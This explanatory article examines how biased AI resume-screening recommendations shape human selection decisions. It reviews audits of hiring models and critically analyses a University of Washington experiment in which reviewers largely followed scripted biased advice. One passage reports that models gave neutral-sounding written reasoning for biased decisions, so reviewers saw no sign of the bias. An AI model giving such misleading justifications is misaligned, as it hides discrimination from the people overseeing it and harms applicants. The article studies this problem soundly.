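# How biased AI recommendations affect human selection decisions

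## How a model's recommendation can change who gets selected

Employers who receive more applications than anyone can read have long used software to narrow the field. That software increasingly runs on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which can compare a resume with a job advertisement and return a score, a label such as "strong match" or a ranked list. A person sees this recommendation before choosing and usually makes the final choice, an arrangement called "human in the loop". *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) cites a ManpowerGroup survey in which more than 90% of companies used AI somewhere in their recruiting process.

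When a model's recommendations favor one demographic group, who gets selected depends on how strong that bias is and how closely the reviewer follows the recommendations.

### From application to interview

Suppose a company advertises an analyst post and receives 100 applications. Someone at the company has written the advertisement and the instructions for the model. The model reads each resume alongside the advertisement and returns, say, a score from 0 to 100. The software sorts the applicants by score and may hide everyone below a cut-off. A recruiter (the reviewer) opens the list, reads some of the resumes with the scores beside them, and puts 20 people on a shortlist. Those 20 get interviews, and a hiring manager picks one of them.

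Mistakes early in this sequence are the hardest to undo. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, describe hiring as a funnel with little capacity at its narrow end. A weak candidate who passes the first screen wastes an interview slot, but the interviewer can still reject that candidate, whereas no interviewer meets a strong candidate whom the screen removed.

A group preference can enter at almost every step, most obviously through the candidate's name. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) had five models score 60 Japanese-format resumes under male and female given names with the same surname. Resumes with female names scored about 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. Deleting the name removed nearly all of that difference, while telling the models to disregard gender had very little effect.

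Models can still make biased decisions when names are removed from resumes. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added one line about membership of a college alumni network to anonymised resumes. Some versions named a historically Black college such as Howard, and others named a mostly White one such as Georgetown. This line was enough to bias the models' decisions. The models' written reasoning contained neutral-sounding grounds for the biased decisions, so a reviewer would have found no sign of bias in it.

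The wording of a job advertisement also affects how models score candidates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) tested six small models that anyone can download, using candidates who differed only in stated gender. Women averaged 7.53 out of 10 for jobs described with words like "collaborative" and 6.72 for jobs described with words like "competitive". Men's scores changed about a third as much, too little to distinguish from chance. The job titles also differed, but the gap for women persisted when the researchers hid them.

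A cut-off can turn a small difference in scores into a difference in who advances. An and colleagues (*AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases*, VoxDev, 2025) gave five models about 361,000 fictitious resumes with randomly assigned qualifications. For one of the models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, group differences in scores were less than half a point on a 100-point scale. With a cut-off of 80, which about 35% of applicants passed, those differences raised Black women's chance of advancing by 1.7 percentage points and lowered Black men's by 1.4, relative to White men. The order in which candidates are listed can also matter. Rozado (*Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, 2026) tested 20 models, and most tended to pick the first candidate when being picked was favourable to the candidate.

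### Selection rate and impact ratio

A group's selection rate is the share of its candidates whom the reviewer chooses. Suppose the 100 applicants are split evenly between groups A and B, and the reviewer shortlists 12 people from A and 8 from B. The selection rates are 24% and 16%. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, here 16/24, or 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule used in the US, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

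The ratio can change a lot in small samples. If the reviewer replaces one person on that shortlist, leaving 11 from A and 9 from B, the ratio rises to 0.82 and the warning disappears. Knowledge at Wharton reports that Prasanna Tambe and his colleagues had this problem when they audited language models, because the disparities they found with the ratio were too imprecise to support strong conclusions. The researchers therefore changed only the names and pronouns on otherwise identical applications and compared the models' ratings. Most of the audits described here use some version of that method.

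### Following the advice

Over-reliance means following an AI recommendation that is wrong or biased. For example, a recruiter over-relies on a "strong match" label if they shortlist the candidate even though the resume lacks the licence the job requires.

Automation bias, one route to over-reliance, is the tendency to use a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as relying too heavily on automated outputs "while discounting contradictory information". The recruiter in the example may never have looked for the licence, because the label seemed to make looking unnecessary. *Computer Says No* (2021), a paper on responsibility for algorithmic decisions, describes automation bias as a mental shortcut that replaces seeking information. It adds that people examine their decisions more thoroughly when they feel accountable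 for them.

*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* uses the term "selective adherence" for adopting algorithmic advice when it matches stereotypes. For example, a recruiter adheres selectively if they accept a low score for a woman applying to be a site engineer but double-check an equally low score for a man. How much a model's bias affects who gets selected could therefore depend on whether the bias matches the common stereotype about who suits a job (congruent bias) or runs against it (incongruent bias).

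Researchers who study advice have a simple measure of how much gets through, the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final choice} - \text{unaided choice}}{\text{advice} - \text{unaided choice}}$$

A weight of 0 means that people chose as they would have alone, and a weight of 1 means that they followed the advice completely. The formula can be rearranged to predict the final choice, which equals the unaided choice plus the weight times the difference between the advice and the unaided choice.

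Now return to the 100 applicants. Working alone, the reviewer picks from group A half the time. The model's recommendations favour A 80% of the time. At a weight of 0.5, A's share of the shortlist is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.5), or 65%. For 20 places:

| Weight of advice | A's share of the shortlist | Chosen from A and B | Selection rates, A and B | Impact ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10 and 10 | 20% and 20% | 1.00 |
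| 0.5 | 65% | 13 and 7 | 26% and 14% | 0.54 |
| 1 | 80% | 16 and 4 | 32% and 8% | 0.25 |

The ratio falls quickly because every place that A gains is a place that B loses. It drops below 0.8 once A's share passes about 55.6%, which takes a weight of only 0.19. A reviewer who moves less than a fifth of the way toward this advice, and so relies mostly on their own judgment, can still produce a shortlist that would draw attention in an audit.

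Selective adherence complicates the arithmetic. Imagine a tool that favours A 80% of the time for half of a company's posts and favours B 80% of the time for the other half, so that its biases cancel overall. Suppose also that the stereotype says A suits the work, and that reviewers give the advice a weight of 0.8 when it favours A and 0.2 when it favours B. A's share is then 74% in the first half and 44% in the second, an average of 59%. A balanced tool has produced an unbalanced result. (The weights are invented.)

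The measure requires knowing what people choose without the AI, which an experiment has to collect separately, and it is meaningless when the AI's recommendation matches that unaided choice. It also averages across reviewers, so a group weight of 0.5 could mean that every reviewer moved halfway toward the AI's recommendation, or that half followed it and half ignored it. Those situations call for different remedies.

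### Which group the models favour

Some evidence is consistent with an older worry that hiring software would repeat historical discrimination. According to a University of Washington summary of 2024 work by Wilson and Caliskan, three language models favoured White-associated names 85% of the time when ranking resumes, and female-associated names 11% of the time.

Newer audits mostly point the other way. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested whether 14 models would advance candidates to a phone screen. Each model assessed 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in having a Black-sounding or White-sounding name. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, advanced candidates with White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often, and it also favoured men. Every model from 2024 or later either showed no reliable racial gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by up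 to 3.01 points. Of the 12 later models tested for gender, ten favoured women and two showed no gap.

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, also found that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates. They suspect that developers overcorrected for bias after the initial training. Karvonen and Marks found larger gaps in the same direction, up to 12% in interview rates, when they added realistic details such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top tenth of candidates.

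There are too many exceptions to conclude that models now favour women and minorities as a rule. An and colleagues found higher scores for women in all five of their models, but lower scores for Black men than for White men in most of them. Gao and colleagues report race gaps without splitting them by gender, which could hide a penalty that falls only on Black men. The two teams also got different results for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which leaned toward men when Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or no and toward women when An and colleagues asked for a score.

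Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, asked six mid-sized models to choose between an equally qualified "Mr. X" and "Ms. X" for 332,044 Indian job advertisements. The share of women chosen ranged from 1.4% to 87.3% across models, and the choices followed stereotypes, with men favoured for construction and women for personal care. The test is artificial, since real reviewers know more about candidates than their titles. Still, the wide range shows that one can infer little about a tool's gender bias from the fact that it uses a language model.

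A single model's bias can also change with the wording of the job advertisement. In Kitahara and Yamaguchi's test, Black candidates scored 8.45 out of 10 and White candidates 7.16 when the advertisement used inclusive wording. When it used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit", the gap almost vanished, with scores of 6.25 and 6.16. Even when average discrimination is near zero, a model may still treat groups differently. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) found minimal average discrimination against minority groups, but the same signs of productivity counted differently for different groups.

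Most of the gaps in mainstream models are small, but they can still matter. The 20 models Rozado tested chose the woman 56.4% of the time in favourable decisions such as promotions and loans. If reviewers adopted those choices outright, the impact ratio for men would be 0.77. If they gave the choices a weight of 0.5, it would be 0.88. For unfavourable decisions such as layoffs, the models came close to parity. These audits can't establish which way a particular employer's tool is biased. To find out, the employer would need to test the tool on its own job advertisements.

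### Stereotypes learned on the job

These audits all look for preferences a model already has, but a model can also acquire one from feedback. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Princeton and the University of Chicago, uses a hiring game borrowed from psychology. The player fills 40 vacancies in a fictional city. Each vacancy attracts one applicant from each of four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, and the player learns immediately whether the hire succeeded. The player isn't told that every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job.

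With these odds, the first Tufa doctor will probably do well. A player who wants successes then has a reason to hire another Tufa doctor rather than try a Weki, who would have done equally well. Over 40 rounds, repeating this choice sorts the groups into different kinds of work.

The researchers measured the sorting on a scale from 0, where each group spreads evenly over four classes of job, to 2, where each group ends up in a single class. Random assignment scores 0.25, because 40 hires never divide perfectly. Human players scored 0.84, the leading models of the time averaged 1.39, and OpenAI's o3 reached 1.83. Newer and larger models sorted more strongly than older and smaller ones, apparently because they were quicker to act on what had worked. The pattern also changed from run to run, so the models were not relying on an existing association with the invented names.

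Asking the models to be fair helped only sometimes, but a bonus that shrank each time they hired from the same group for the same class of job worked for nearly all of them. In a related task about placing refugees, giving the models each person's age and education also reduced the sorting for most of them. Real resumes contain far more than a group label, so the finding is mainly relevant to tools that keep a record of past hires and how they turned out. An audit before deployment could not detect a stereotype that such a tool has not yet formed, and two employers using the same model could end up with opposite stereotypes.

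### Resumes that the model wrote

Models can also prefer their own writing, a bias that doesn't appear to involve demographics. Many applicants now write their resumes with the same models that employers use to read them. Xu and colleagues took 2,245 resumes written by people before such tools were common, had models rewrite only the opening summary, and asked each model to choose between its own version and the original. With writing quality controlled for, the larger models showed a self-preference of 67% to 82%. That figure is the difference between two probabilities, so 82% means a model picked its own version about 91 times in 100. The models kept choosing their own summaries even when human judges thought the human-written one was better.

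The researchers then simulated a shortlist in which five candidates, each with a human-written and a model-written resume, competed for four interview slots. An unbiased screen would pick two resumes of each kind on average. Candidates who had used the screening model were 23% to 60% more likely to make the list, depending on the occupation. Telling GPT-4o to ignore who wrote the text cut its preference for its own writing from 82% to 61%, and combining its votes with those of two small models cut it to 30%. If some groups have less access to these tools or use them less, this preference would also put those groups at a disadvantage, though the study did not measure that. A reviewer checking the shortlist for racial or gender bias would have little reason to check whether the model favored its own writing.

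### Filter or transmitter

A person who reviews biased recommendations might correct the bias or pass it on. A recruiter could notice that the tool keeps passing over good candidates from one group and put them back. VoxDev calls human oversight essential for this reason, and laws that require human review rest on the same hope. But the recruiter could also simply approve the biased list. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues for something close to the second view. It cites research in which people, including experts, scrutinised less once they had an algorithm's advice and were typically wrong about when to depart from it.

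Psychology offers some support for both expectations. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) contrasts automation bias with algorithm aversion, the tendency to give a machine's advice too little weight, and identifies the type of task and the level of automation as indicators of which will dominate. Time pressure and complex tasks may push people toward over-reliance.

However, aversion to the tool's advice would not by itself make a reviewer a good filter. A reviewer who ignores every recommendation gives the advice a weight of 0, which avoids the tool's bias but also loses its help and leaves the reviewer's own biases in place. To filter well, the reviewer has to give biased advice less weight while still giving sound advice a high weight. That requires telling them apart, often from one resume at a time, when the bias may be visible only across hundreds.

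## The University of Washington resume-screening experiment

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment to test whether reviewers filter out biased advice. Real hiring data can't easily show this, because nobody knows whom a recruiter would have chosen without the advice. The researchers asked 528 people in the US to choose candidates for interview, sometimes with recommendations that appeared to come from an AI model. They had scripted the recommendations, so they knew exactly how biased the advice was. Participants mostly chose candidates from whichever group the recommendations favoured, whether that group was White or non-White.

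The experiment copies an arrangement most employers say they use. In a 2024 survey the researchers cite, only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review.

### The task

Each participant screened candidates for four jobs, one at a time. For each job, they read a short description and five resumes, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. When the time ran out, the resumes disappeared and participants had to submit their choices. The researchers set the time limit to allow about a minute per qualified candidate, which they considered realistic for resume screening.

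Two of the five candidates were White, and two others were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the participant. These four had similar qualifications. The fifth was a decoy whose work history came from a different occupation and whose race was not one of the two being compared. He helped disguise the study's purpose and served as an attention check, since the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose him.

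The vacancies came from 16 jobs. Eight were high-status, paying roughly $110,000 to $135,000 a year, such as construction manager, nurse practitioner and computer systems analyst. The other eight were low-status, paying $30,000 to $35,000, such as housekeeper, usher and textile presser. Each participant saw only high-status or only low-status jobs. Status matters because a common American stereotype links White people with high-status work and other groups with low-status work.

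The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Their average age was 39, about 70% were White, and each received $8.65 for roughly 25 minutes. The researchers told them the study was about whether AI recommendations resemble human ones and save time, and revealed its real purpose only at the end.

### Making the candidates equal

To compare how people treat different groups, the researchers needed candidates who differed in race and very little else. They had GPT-4o write eight work histories for each job and asked 40 people to rate how qualified each history made a candidate seem. For each job, they kept the four histories with the most similar ratings. They also removed the employment dates, because the raters said they had used them to judge quality.

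The matching was good but imperfect. By the researchers' measure, the remaining differences were small in 12 of the 16 jobs but still large for home health aides. Each history had fewer than five ratings on average, which is not many for detecting small differences.

The researchers then signaled each candidate's race through his name and memberships. A Black candidate could be called Jamal Washington and listed as treasurer of the Black Student Union and a member of a Haitian American heritage club. A White candidate could be called Gary O'Brien and belong to a plain "Student Union" and an English American heritage club. The researchers left the word "White" off the student groups because it might have suggested White supremacism. All the candidates were men, so the experiment can't show how race and gender interact.

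These signals are much stronger than names alone, which many audits use. A participant who read the resumes would almost certainly notice which candidates were Black, Asian or Hispanic.

### Making the recommendations biased

Recommended candidates had a green tick beside their resumes, and rejected candidates had a red cross. Participants saw no recommendations for the first vacancy. For the other three, they saw a neutral set, a moderately biased set and a severely biased set, in random order.

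In the neutral set, the tool recommended one White and one non-White candidate. In the severe set, it recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. No known hiring tool is that biased, but the researchers wanted to find out how far people would follow the recommendations.

The researchers based the moderate recommendations on three real models from Wilson and Caliskan's 2024 work. The models turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can measure how closely a resume matches a job description. The researchers used them to rank 16,384 versions of their resumes, then looked at the top 10% for each job. They used White candidates' share of those places to set how often the moderate recommendations favoured White candidates. Averaged over the three racial comparisons, that share was 73.7% for high-status jobs and 76.5% for low-status jobs, but it ranged from 47%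 to 98% depending on the job and the comparison group.

To test bias in the opposite direction, the researchers reversed the rates for some participants, so that the moderate recommendations favoured non-White candidates just as often. Each participant saw either the two "congruent" sets or the two "incongruent" ones.

Those labels are confusing for low-status jobs such as housekeeper and usher, because "congruent" advice favours White candidates in the moderate condition and non-White candidates in the severe one. Severe congruent bias follows the stereotype, which favours White candidates only for high-status jobs. Moderate congruent bias follows the real models, which favoured White candidates for both kinds of job. Wilson told the Tech Policy Lab, a University of Washington research group, that the models in the 2024 work had preferred White and male candidates even for jobs not usually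 associated with those groups. It is simpler to sort the results by which group the recommendations favoured.

### What people chose

The researchers measured how often a participant chose two White candidates and one non-White candidate, which they call preferring White candidates. The table gives the probabilities their statistical model estimated, with the original labels in brackets.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs: chance of a White majority | Low-status jobs: chance of a White majority |
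|---|---|---|
| None | .493 | .414 |
| Neutral | .488 | .537 |
| Moderate, favouring White candidates | .750 (congruent) | .704 (congruent) |
| Severe, favouring White candidates | .904 (congruent) | .848 (incongruent) |
| Moderate, favouring non-White candidates | .250 (incongruent) | .227 (incongruent) |
| Severe, favouring non-White candidates | .093 (incongruent) | .138 (congruent) |

Without recommendations, participants chose mostly White candidates about half the time for high-status jobs and somewhat less often for low-status ones. Neutral recommendations made no significant difference. Biased recommendations moved choices far in the direction of the bias. For high-status jobs, severe bias in favour of White candidates raised the chance of a White majority from 49% to 90%, and severe bias against them lowered it to 9%. Results were similar whether the non-White candidates were Black,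 Asian or Hispanic.

The evidence is stronger for severe bias than for moderate bias. All four severe conditions differed significantly from both the trials without AI and the neutral trials. For moderate bias, five of the eight such comparisons were significant. The other three showed differences in the same direction, but they weren't significant.

### What "90%" means

The best-known figure from this experiment is easy to misread. Wilson and colleagues write in their abstract that people favour the AI's preferred candidates up to 90% of the time. A University of Washington news release says participants followed the AI's picks around 90% of the time. *BiasLab* (2026), a paper about measuring bias in language models, repeats the figure as the rate at which people selected the favoured candidates.

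The number is the chance that two of the three choices came from the favoured group. The researchers removed the trials with the decoy, so in every trial analysed, the participant chose three of the four qualified candidates and left one out. When the AI's recommendations were severely biased towards White candidates for high-status jobs, the person left out was non-White 90% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

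Selection rates follow from this. Let *p* be the chance of a White majority. A participant chooses two White candidates with probability *p* and one with probability 1 − *p*, which averages to 1 + *p* out of two. The number of non-White candidates chosen averages 2 − *p* out of two. So:

$$\text{White selection rate} = \frac{1+p}{2} \qquad \text{non-White selection rate} = \frac{2-p}{2}$$

In 100 trials with *p* at .904, participants would choose both White candidates and one non-White candidate about 90 times, and both non-White candidates and one White candidate about ten times. White candidates would get about 190 of their 200 possible places and non-White candidates about 110 of theirs, giving selection rates of 95% and 55% and an impact ratio of .58. Under moderate bias, with *p* at .750, the rates would be 87.5% and 62.5% and the ratio .71.

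Both ratios are below the .8 warning threshold. In this task, the ratio falls below .8 once either group has more than a two-in-three chance of being the majority, and it did so in all eight biased conditions.

However, the task also limits how low the ratio can go. Even if every participant had followed the severe recommendations, they would still have needed a third candidate, and the only qualified ones left belonged to the other group, so the lowest possible ratio is .50. If participants had chosen two people instead of three, following every recommendation would have taken the ratio to zero. The .58 figure is therefore not a reliable forecast for an employer's own hiring, where the ratio would depend on how many applicants compete for each place.

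Each participant saw only one severe trial, so the experiment can't show how consistently any individual followed the recommendations, and .904 doesn't mean that 90% of recruiters obey. The same result would appear if everyone had a 90% chance of following the recommendations, or if 81% of people always followed them and the other 19% chose as they would have alone. Training could help in either case, but an employer could identify unusually compliant reviewers only in the second.

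### How much of the bias got through

The weight of advice puts the conditions on a common scale. The researchers don't report it, but one can calculate it from their figures. For high-status jobs with severe bias favouring White candidates, the unaided choice is .493, the advice is 1 and the final choice is .904:

$$\frac{.904-.493}{1-.493} = .81$$

People moved about four-fifths of the way from their unaided choices to the recommendations. The next table gives the same calculation for every biased condition, with the selection rates and impact ratios.

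| Job status | Bias | Group favoured | Weight of advice | Selection rates, White and non-White | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Moderate | White | 1.05 | 88% and 63% | .71 |
| High | Moderate | Non-White | 1.06 | 63% and 88% | .71 |
| High | Severe | White | .81 | 95% and 55% | .58 |
| High | Severe | Non-White | .81 | 55% and 95% | .57 |
| Low | Moderate | White | .83 | 85% and 65% | .76 |
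| Low | Moderate | Non-White | 1.04 | 61% and 89% | .69 |
| Low | Severe | White | .74 | 92% and 58% | .62 |
| Low | Severe | Non-White | .67 | 57% and 93% | .61 |

The calculation is approximate because how often the recommendations favoured White candidates and how often people chose a White majority are slightly different measures. Wilson and colleagues make the same comparison when they test whether people's choices matched the AI's. They found no significant difference under moderate bias. Under severe bias, people's choices were 9 to 15 percentage points less skewed than the recommendations.

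Wilson concluded in the University of Washington release that "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases." The weights fit that conclusion, since they are near 1 for most of the moderate conditions and lower for all the severe ones. But the moderate weights are imprecise. After exclusions, only about 70 trials remained in each moderate condition, assuming the discarded trials were evenly spread. A result of 75% therefore has a margin of error of roughly ten points, and the weight could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.5, which includes the .81 found for severe bias. All four moderate results are a few points more extreme than the severe weights would predict, so people may well have resisted severe bias a little more. Still, failing to find a difference is weak evidence that people copied moderate bias exactly.

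The weights show no sign of selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. For high-status jobs, severe recommendations had the same weight (.81) whether they favoured White candidates, as the stereotype does, or non-White candidates. For low-status jobs, the stereotypical recommendations had slightly less influence (.67 against .74), but using the neutral trials as the baseline instead of the trials without AI swaps the two figures almost exactly.

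So if a tool favours a minority group, reviewers' stereotypes won't necessarily cancel out the bias. This matters because several of the newer audits found that models slightly favour women and minorities. The experiment's result also means that changing a tool's recommendations could change who gets interviews even if reviewers' attitudes stay the same.

### Who followed the recommendations

After the task, the researchers asked participants how good the recommendations were and how important they had been to their decisions. About 53% called them good and 8% called them poor. About 15% said the recommendations had not been important.

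Those opinions helped predict people's choices, but people who dismissed the recommendations often followed them anyway. Among participants who rated the recommendations poor, severe bias toward non-White candidates for high-status jobs made a White majority 44.6% less likely than in trials without AI. People who said the recommendations were unimportant changed their choices by 4% on average under severe congruent bias, but by 49.3% under severe incongruent bias.

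The researchers suggest that stereotypical bias is easier to resist because it is easier to notice. They cite a German experiment in which people relied less on recommendations once they noticed the bias. The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it here comes from very few people. Eight percent of 528 is about 42 participants, with only around ten in any one combination of job status and direction of bias. About 20 participants per combination called the recommendations unimportant. Participants also gave these opinions after choosing. Someone who had just followed the ticks might call them important for that reason, so we can't tell from the opinions what caused the choices.

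Experience with hiring or managing employees made no clear difference, and neither did having heard about AI in hiring. The researchers started with every possible influence in their model and removed those that added little to its fit, including these two. In a separate analysis, the combination of recommendation type and job status, which mostly reflects which group the ticks favoured, accounted for 77% of what the model could explain, compared with 0.5% for hiring experience.

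Participants' individual scores on a test of racial associations also did little to explain whom they chose. The researchers used an implicit association test, a sorting task based on reaction times. A participant might press one key for both White faces and words like "capable", and another for both Black faces and words like "incapable". Then the pairings switch. If people sort faster when White faces share a key with "capable", researchers take this as evidence that they associate White people with higher status. On average, participants showed that association in all three racial comparisons.

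The researchers also asked about explicit beliefs, which dropped out as well. But most of those questions began "As viewed by society", and the rest asked about matters such as the prestige of the jobs each group typically gets, so a person could score high by recognising inequality while disapproving of it. The result therefore doesn't show that prejudice has no effect on how people use AI recommendations. In a further analysis aimed at predicting choices, both explicit beliefs and implicit associations played a modest role.

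### Taking a bias test first

Some participants took the implicit association test before they screened resumes, and others took it afterwards. The researchers wanted to know whether the test, which some employers use in bias training, would make people's choices less stereotypical.

Participants who screened resumes before taking the test favoured White candidates more for high-status jobs than for low-status ones. Taking the test first shrank or reversed that difference. For high-status jobs, preference for Black candidates rose by 13.0% and preference for Hispanic candidates by 12.7%. For Asian candidates, the change came from low-status jobs, where preference for them fell by 12.6%.

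The overall interaction between test order and job status was significant (p = .006, below the conventional .05 threshold), but when Wilson and colleagues compared individual conditions, none of the differences was significant. Test order therefore seems to have had some effect, but the data don't establish in which conditions or how large it was. The 13% refers to the chance of choosing a majority from one group. If it means 13 percentage points, each group's selection rate moved by only 6.5 points.

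A bigger problem is that the result isn't specific to biased AI, because it averages over all the trials, including those with neutral recommendations and those with none. Showing that the test protects people from a biased tool would require evidence that it reduced the influence of biased recommendations in particular. The study checked whether the effect of recommendation type depended on test order, taking job status into account, and that interaction was far from significant (p = .62). The simpler interaction, without job status, narrowly missed significance (p = .058). The University of Washington release's statement that bias dropped 13% when people began with the test is therefore too strong, as is the paper's conclusion that such tests can make people more resilient to biased AI.

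It's also unclear why the test would work. Since people's scores did not predict their choices, the researchers suggest that other ways of making people think about stereotypes might work just as well. Sorting faces by race alongside words like "incompetent" may instead have revealed the purpose of the study, and participants might then have chosen more carefully because they knew someone was looking for bias. A recruiter who takes such a test once a year may not react the same way.

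There is better evidence for telling people their scores on these tests. Alesina, Carlana and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing Stereotypes*, studied teachers in Italian schools, who gave immigrant students lower grades than native students of comparable ability. When teachers learned their own scores before grading, the gap narrowed. In a second experiment, general advice about bias worked about as well on average, but teachers with stronger negative stereotypes changed their behaviour only when they learned their own scores. The teachers in these experiments had no AI recommendations, and telling people their scores is a more targeted intervention than only having them take a test.

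Some employers may already be getting firmer advice than the data support. According to the Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director-led study inspiring HR process changes* (2025), the business magazine Inc. recommended, based on the experiment, that hiring staff take a test for subconscious bias before making choices. The test takes about five minutes, so it is easy to try, but an employer that relied on it instead of fixing a biased tool would be taking a considerable risk.

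### Following a tool when the candidates are equal

The experiment shows that biased recommendations changed people's choices. Whether the participants were being careless is harder to say.

The four main candidates were about equally qualified, so following the AI's ticks did not lower the quality of the candidates chosen. For someone with a minute per resume, a recommendation is a reasonable way to break a tie between four similar candidates. Participants also had grounds for trusting the tool, because it never recommended the decoy and so was right in the one case where qualifications clearly differed.

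The bias was also hard to detect, even though the candidates' races were obvious. Each participant saw only one moderate and one severe trial. An unbiased tool that picked two of the four equal candidates at random would produce the severe pattern a third of the time, because both candidates come from the same group in two of the six possible pairs. Participants who saw this pattern once had little reason to conclude that the tool was biased, but a recruiter who saw it 50 times would have a very good reason to.

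Participants who did suspect bias could not make a balanced selection, because they had to fill three places and each group had two qualified candidates. If the tool showed ticks beside both White candidates and crosses beside both Black candidates, a participant who chose both White candidates and one Black candidate would be classed as favouring White candidates. To be classed as resisting, he would have to drop a recommended White candidate and choose both Black candidates that the tool had rejected. Some people who followed the recommendations might have chosen one candidate from each group if they had been filling two places. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that researchers should also test tasks in which people choose a variable number of candidates.

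The outcome can still be harmful, because candidates near a real cut-off are often close in quality. A tool that breaks most ties in favour of one group can create a large, discriminatory gap in selection rates even if every individual choice is defensible because no reviewer picks a weaker candidate. But we can't tell from the experiment whether people would follow a biased recommendation when the rejected candidate was visibly better. Many would presumably hesitate, so .81 may be too high a weight for that situation.

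### Excluded trials

The 575 people who originally took part completed 2,300 trials, and the analysis uses 1,526 of them. The researchers removed 345 trials, or 15%, because the participant chose the decoy. They removed another 429 because the first wave of the experiment showed neutral and moderate recommendations in the wrong proportions.

The error mainly reduces the precision of the results. It affected only the neutral and moderate conditions, which lost over 40% of their remaining trials as a result. The researchers kept the first wave's severe trials and its trials without AI, and explained that those responses did not differ significantly from those in the later waves.

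Removing the trials in which people chose the decoy could bias the results in either direction. The tool always rejected the decoy, so anyone who chose him was going against its advice, and excluding these trials may have made participants look more compliant than they were. If the missing 15% had chosen between the groups at random, adding them back would lower the .904 to roughly .84 and the weight of advice from .81 to about .69. But a person choosing three of the five candidates at random would avoid the decoy 40% of the time, so some inattentive trials probably remain in the data and make people look less compliant than they were. Neither problem is large enough to explain a shift from 49% to 90%.

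### Scripted recommendations

The researchers scripted the AI recommendations instead of having a model assess the candidates during the experiment. They explain in the University of Washington release that this let them keep to the rates of bias from their larger study of real models. Scripting was a sensible way to measure cause and effect, because a live model would have varied in ways they couldn't control. They also note that researchers without access to companies' own systems need other kinds of studies to establish the risks.

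Because the recommendations were scripted, it matters more whether the "moderate" bias is realistic. The rates came from three models that share a base model and measure how similar two texts are. Many newer tools instead ask a chatbot model to judge each candidate. In the later models that Gao and colleagues tested this way, racial gaps were at most about three percentage points. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and found no demographic gap in hiring that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. In yes-or-no shortlisting decisions, the rates for Black and White candidates differed by at most half a percentage point.

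Vohra and Ravikiran caution that their result doesn't prove any deployed system is fair. They used 12 basic hiring profiles and short prompts, and Karvonen and Marks found larger gaps when they added realistic details about the employer. Even so, a tool that gives White candidates 74% of its recommendations is far more biased than most recent chatbot models appear to be. If a tool favoured White candidates only 52% of the time and people gave its advice a weight of .8, the impact ratio in this task would be about .98. The University of Washington experiment is better evidence of how people respond to a biased tool than of how much bias today's tools add to hiring.

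### Lay participants and the missing human adviser

Most of the participants were not recruiters, and their choices had no consequences for anyone. They didn't have to justify a shortlist to a manager or work with the person they hired. Professional recruiters might check the tool's recommendations more carefully, or rely on them more after months of use. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that recruiters' own lists of candidates on a Danish job portal were fairer by gender than the AI's.

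Participants with more hiring experience did not behave detectably differently. However, the researchers' question about experience covered managing employees as well as hiring them, so it would not have separated professional recruiters from people who had once supervised a colleague. The researchers call for observational studies of experienced recruiters. Aylin Caliskan, the senior author, said in the University of Washington release that privacy concerns make it almost impossible to get real hiring data.

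The sample also matters for the finding that people treated the groups equally without AI. Wilson and colleagues see this as a possible sign of progress since earlier studies of discrimination. But Gao and colleagues cite a field experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies, which found that employers contacted applicants with White-sounding names 1.6 percentage points more often. The online experiment could not have detected a gap that small, because it had roughly 245 unaided trials for each type of job and a margin of error of about six points. Participants may also have chosen more fairly than usual because they knew that researchers would see their choices. If real recruiters start with a preference for White candidates, a fair tool might reduce discrimination, but this experiment could show almost none of that benefit because its participants showed no such preference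 without AI.

Finally, every recommendation in the experiment came from a supposed AI, so we can't tell whether people were responding to AI or just to advice. The same ticks and crosses from a colleague might have had as much influence, or more. In their own study of recruiters, *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022) hypothesized that recruiters trust human experts more than algorithms. The University of Washington researchers argue that biased AI compromises people's autonomy, and a comparison with a human adviser would help to show whether AI poses a special problem. An employer deciding whether to install a screening tool needs that comparison less, because its recruiters would otherwise work without the tool's recommendations, and the experiment did test that alternative.

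## Noticing biased advice and agreeing with it: experiments in Germany and the Netherlands

To correct a biased tool, a reviewer has to notice that something is wrong and be willing to change it. The University of Washington experiment measured what people chose, which reveals little about either step. Researchers in Germany asked people whether they had noticed a bias, and researchers in the Netherlands tested whether people follow advice more readily when it fits a prejudice about the person they are judging.

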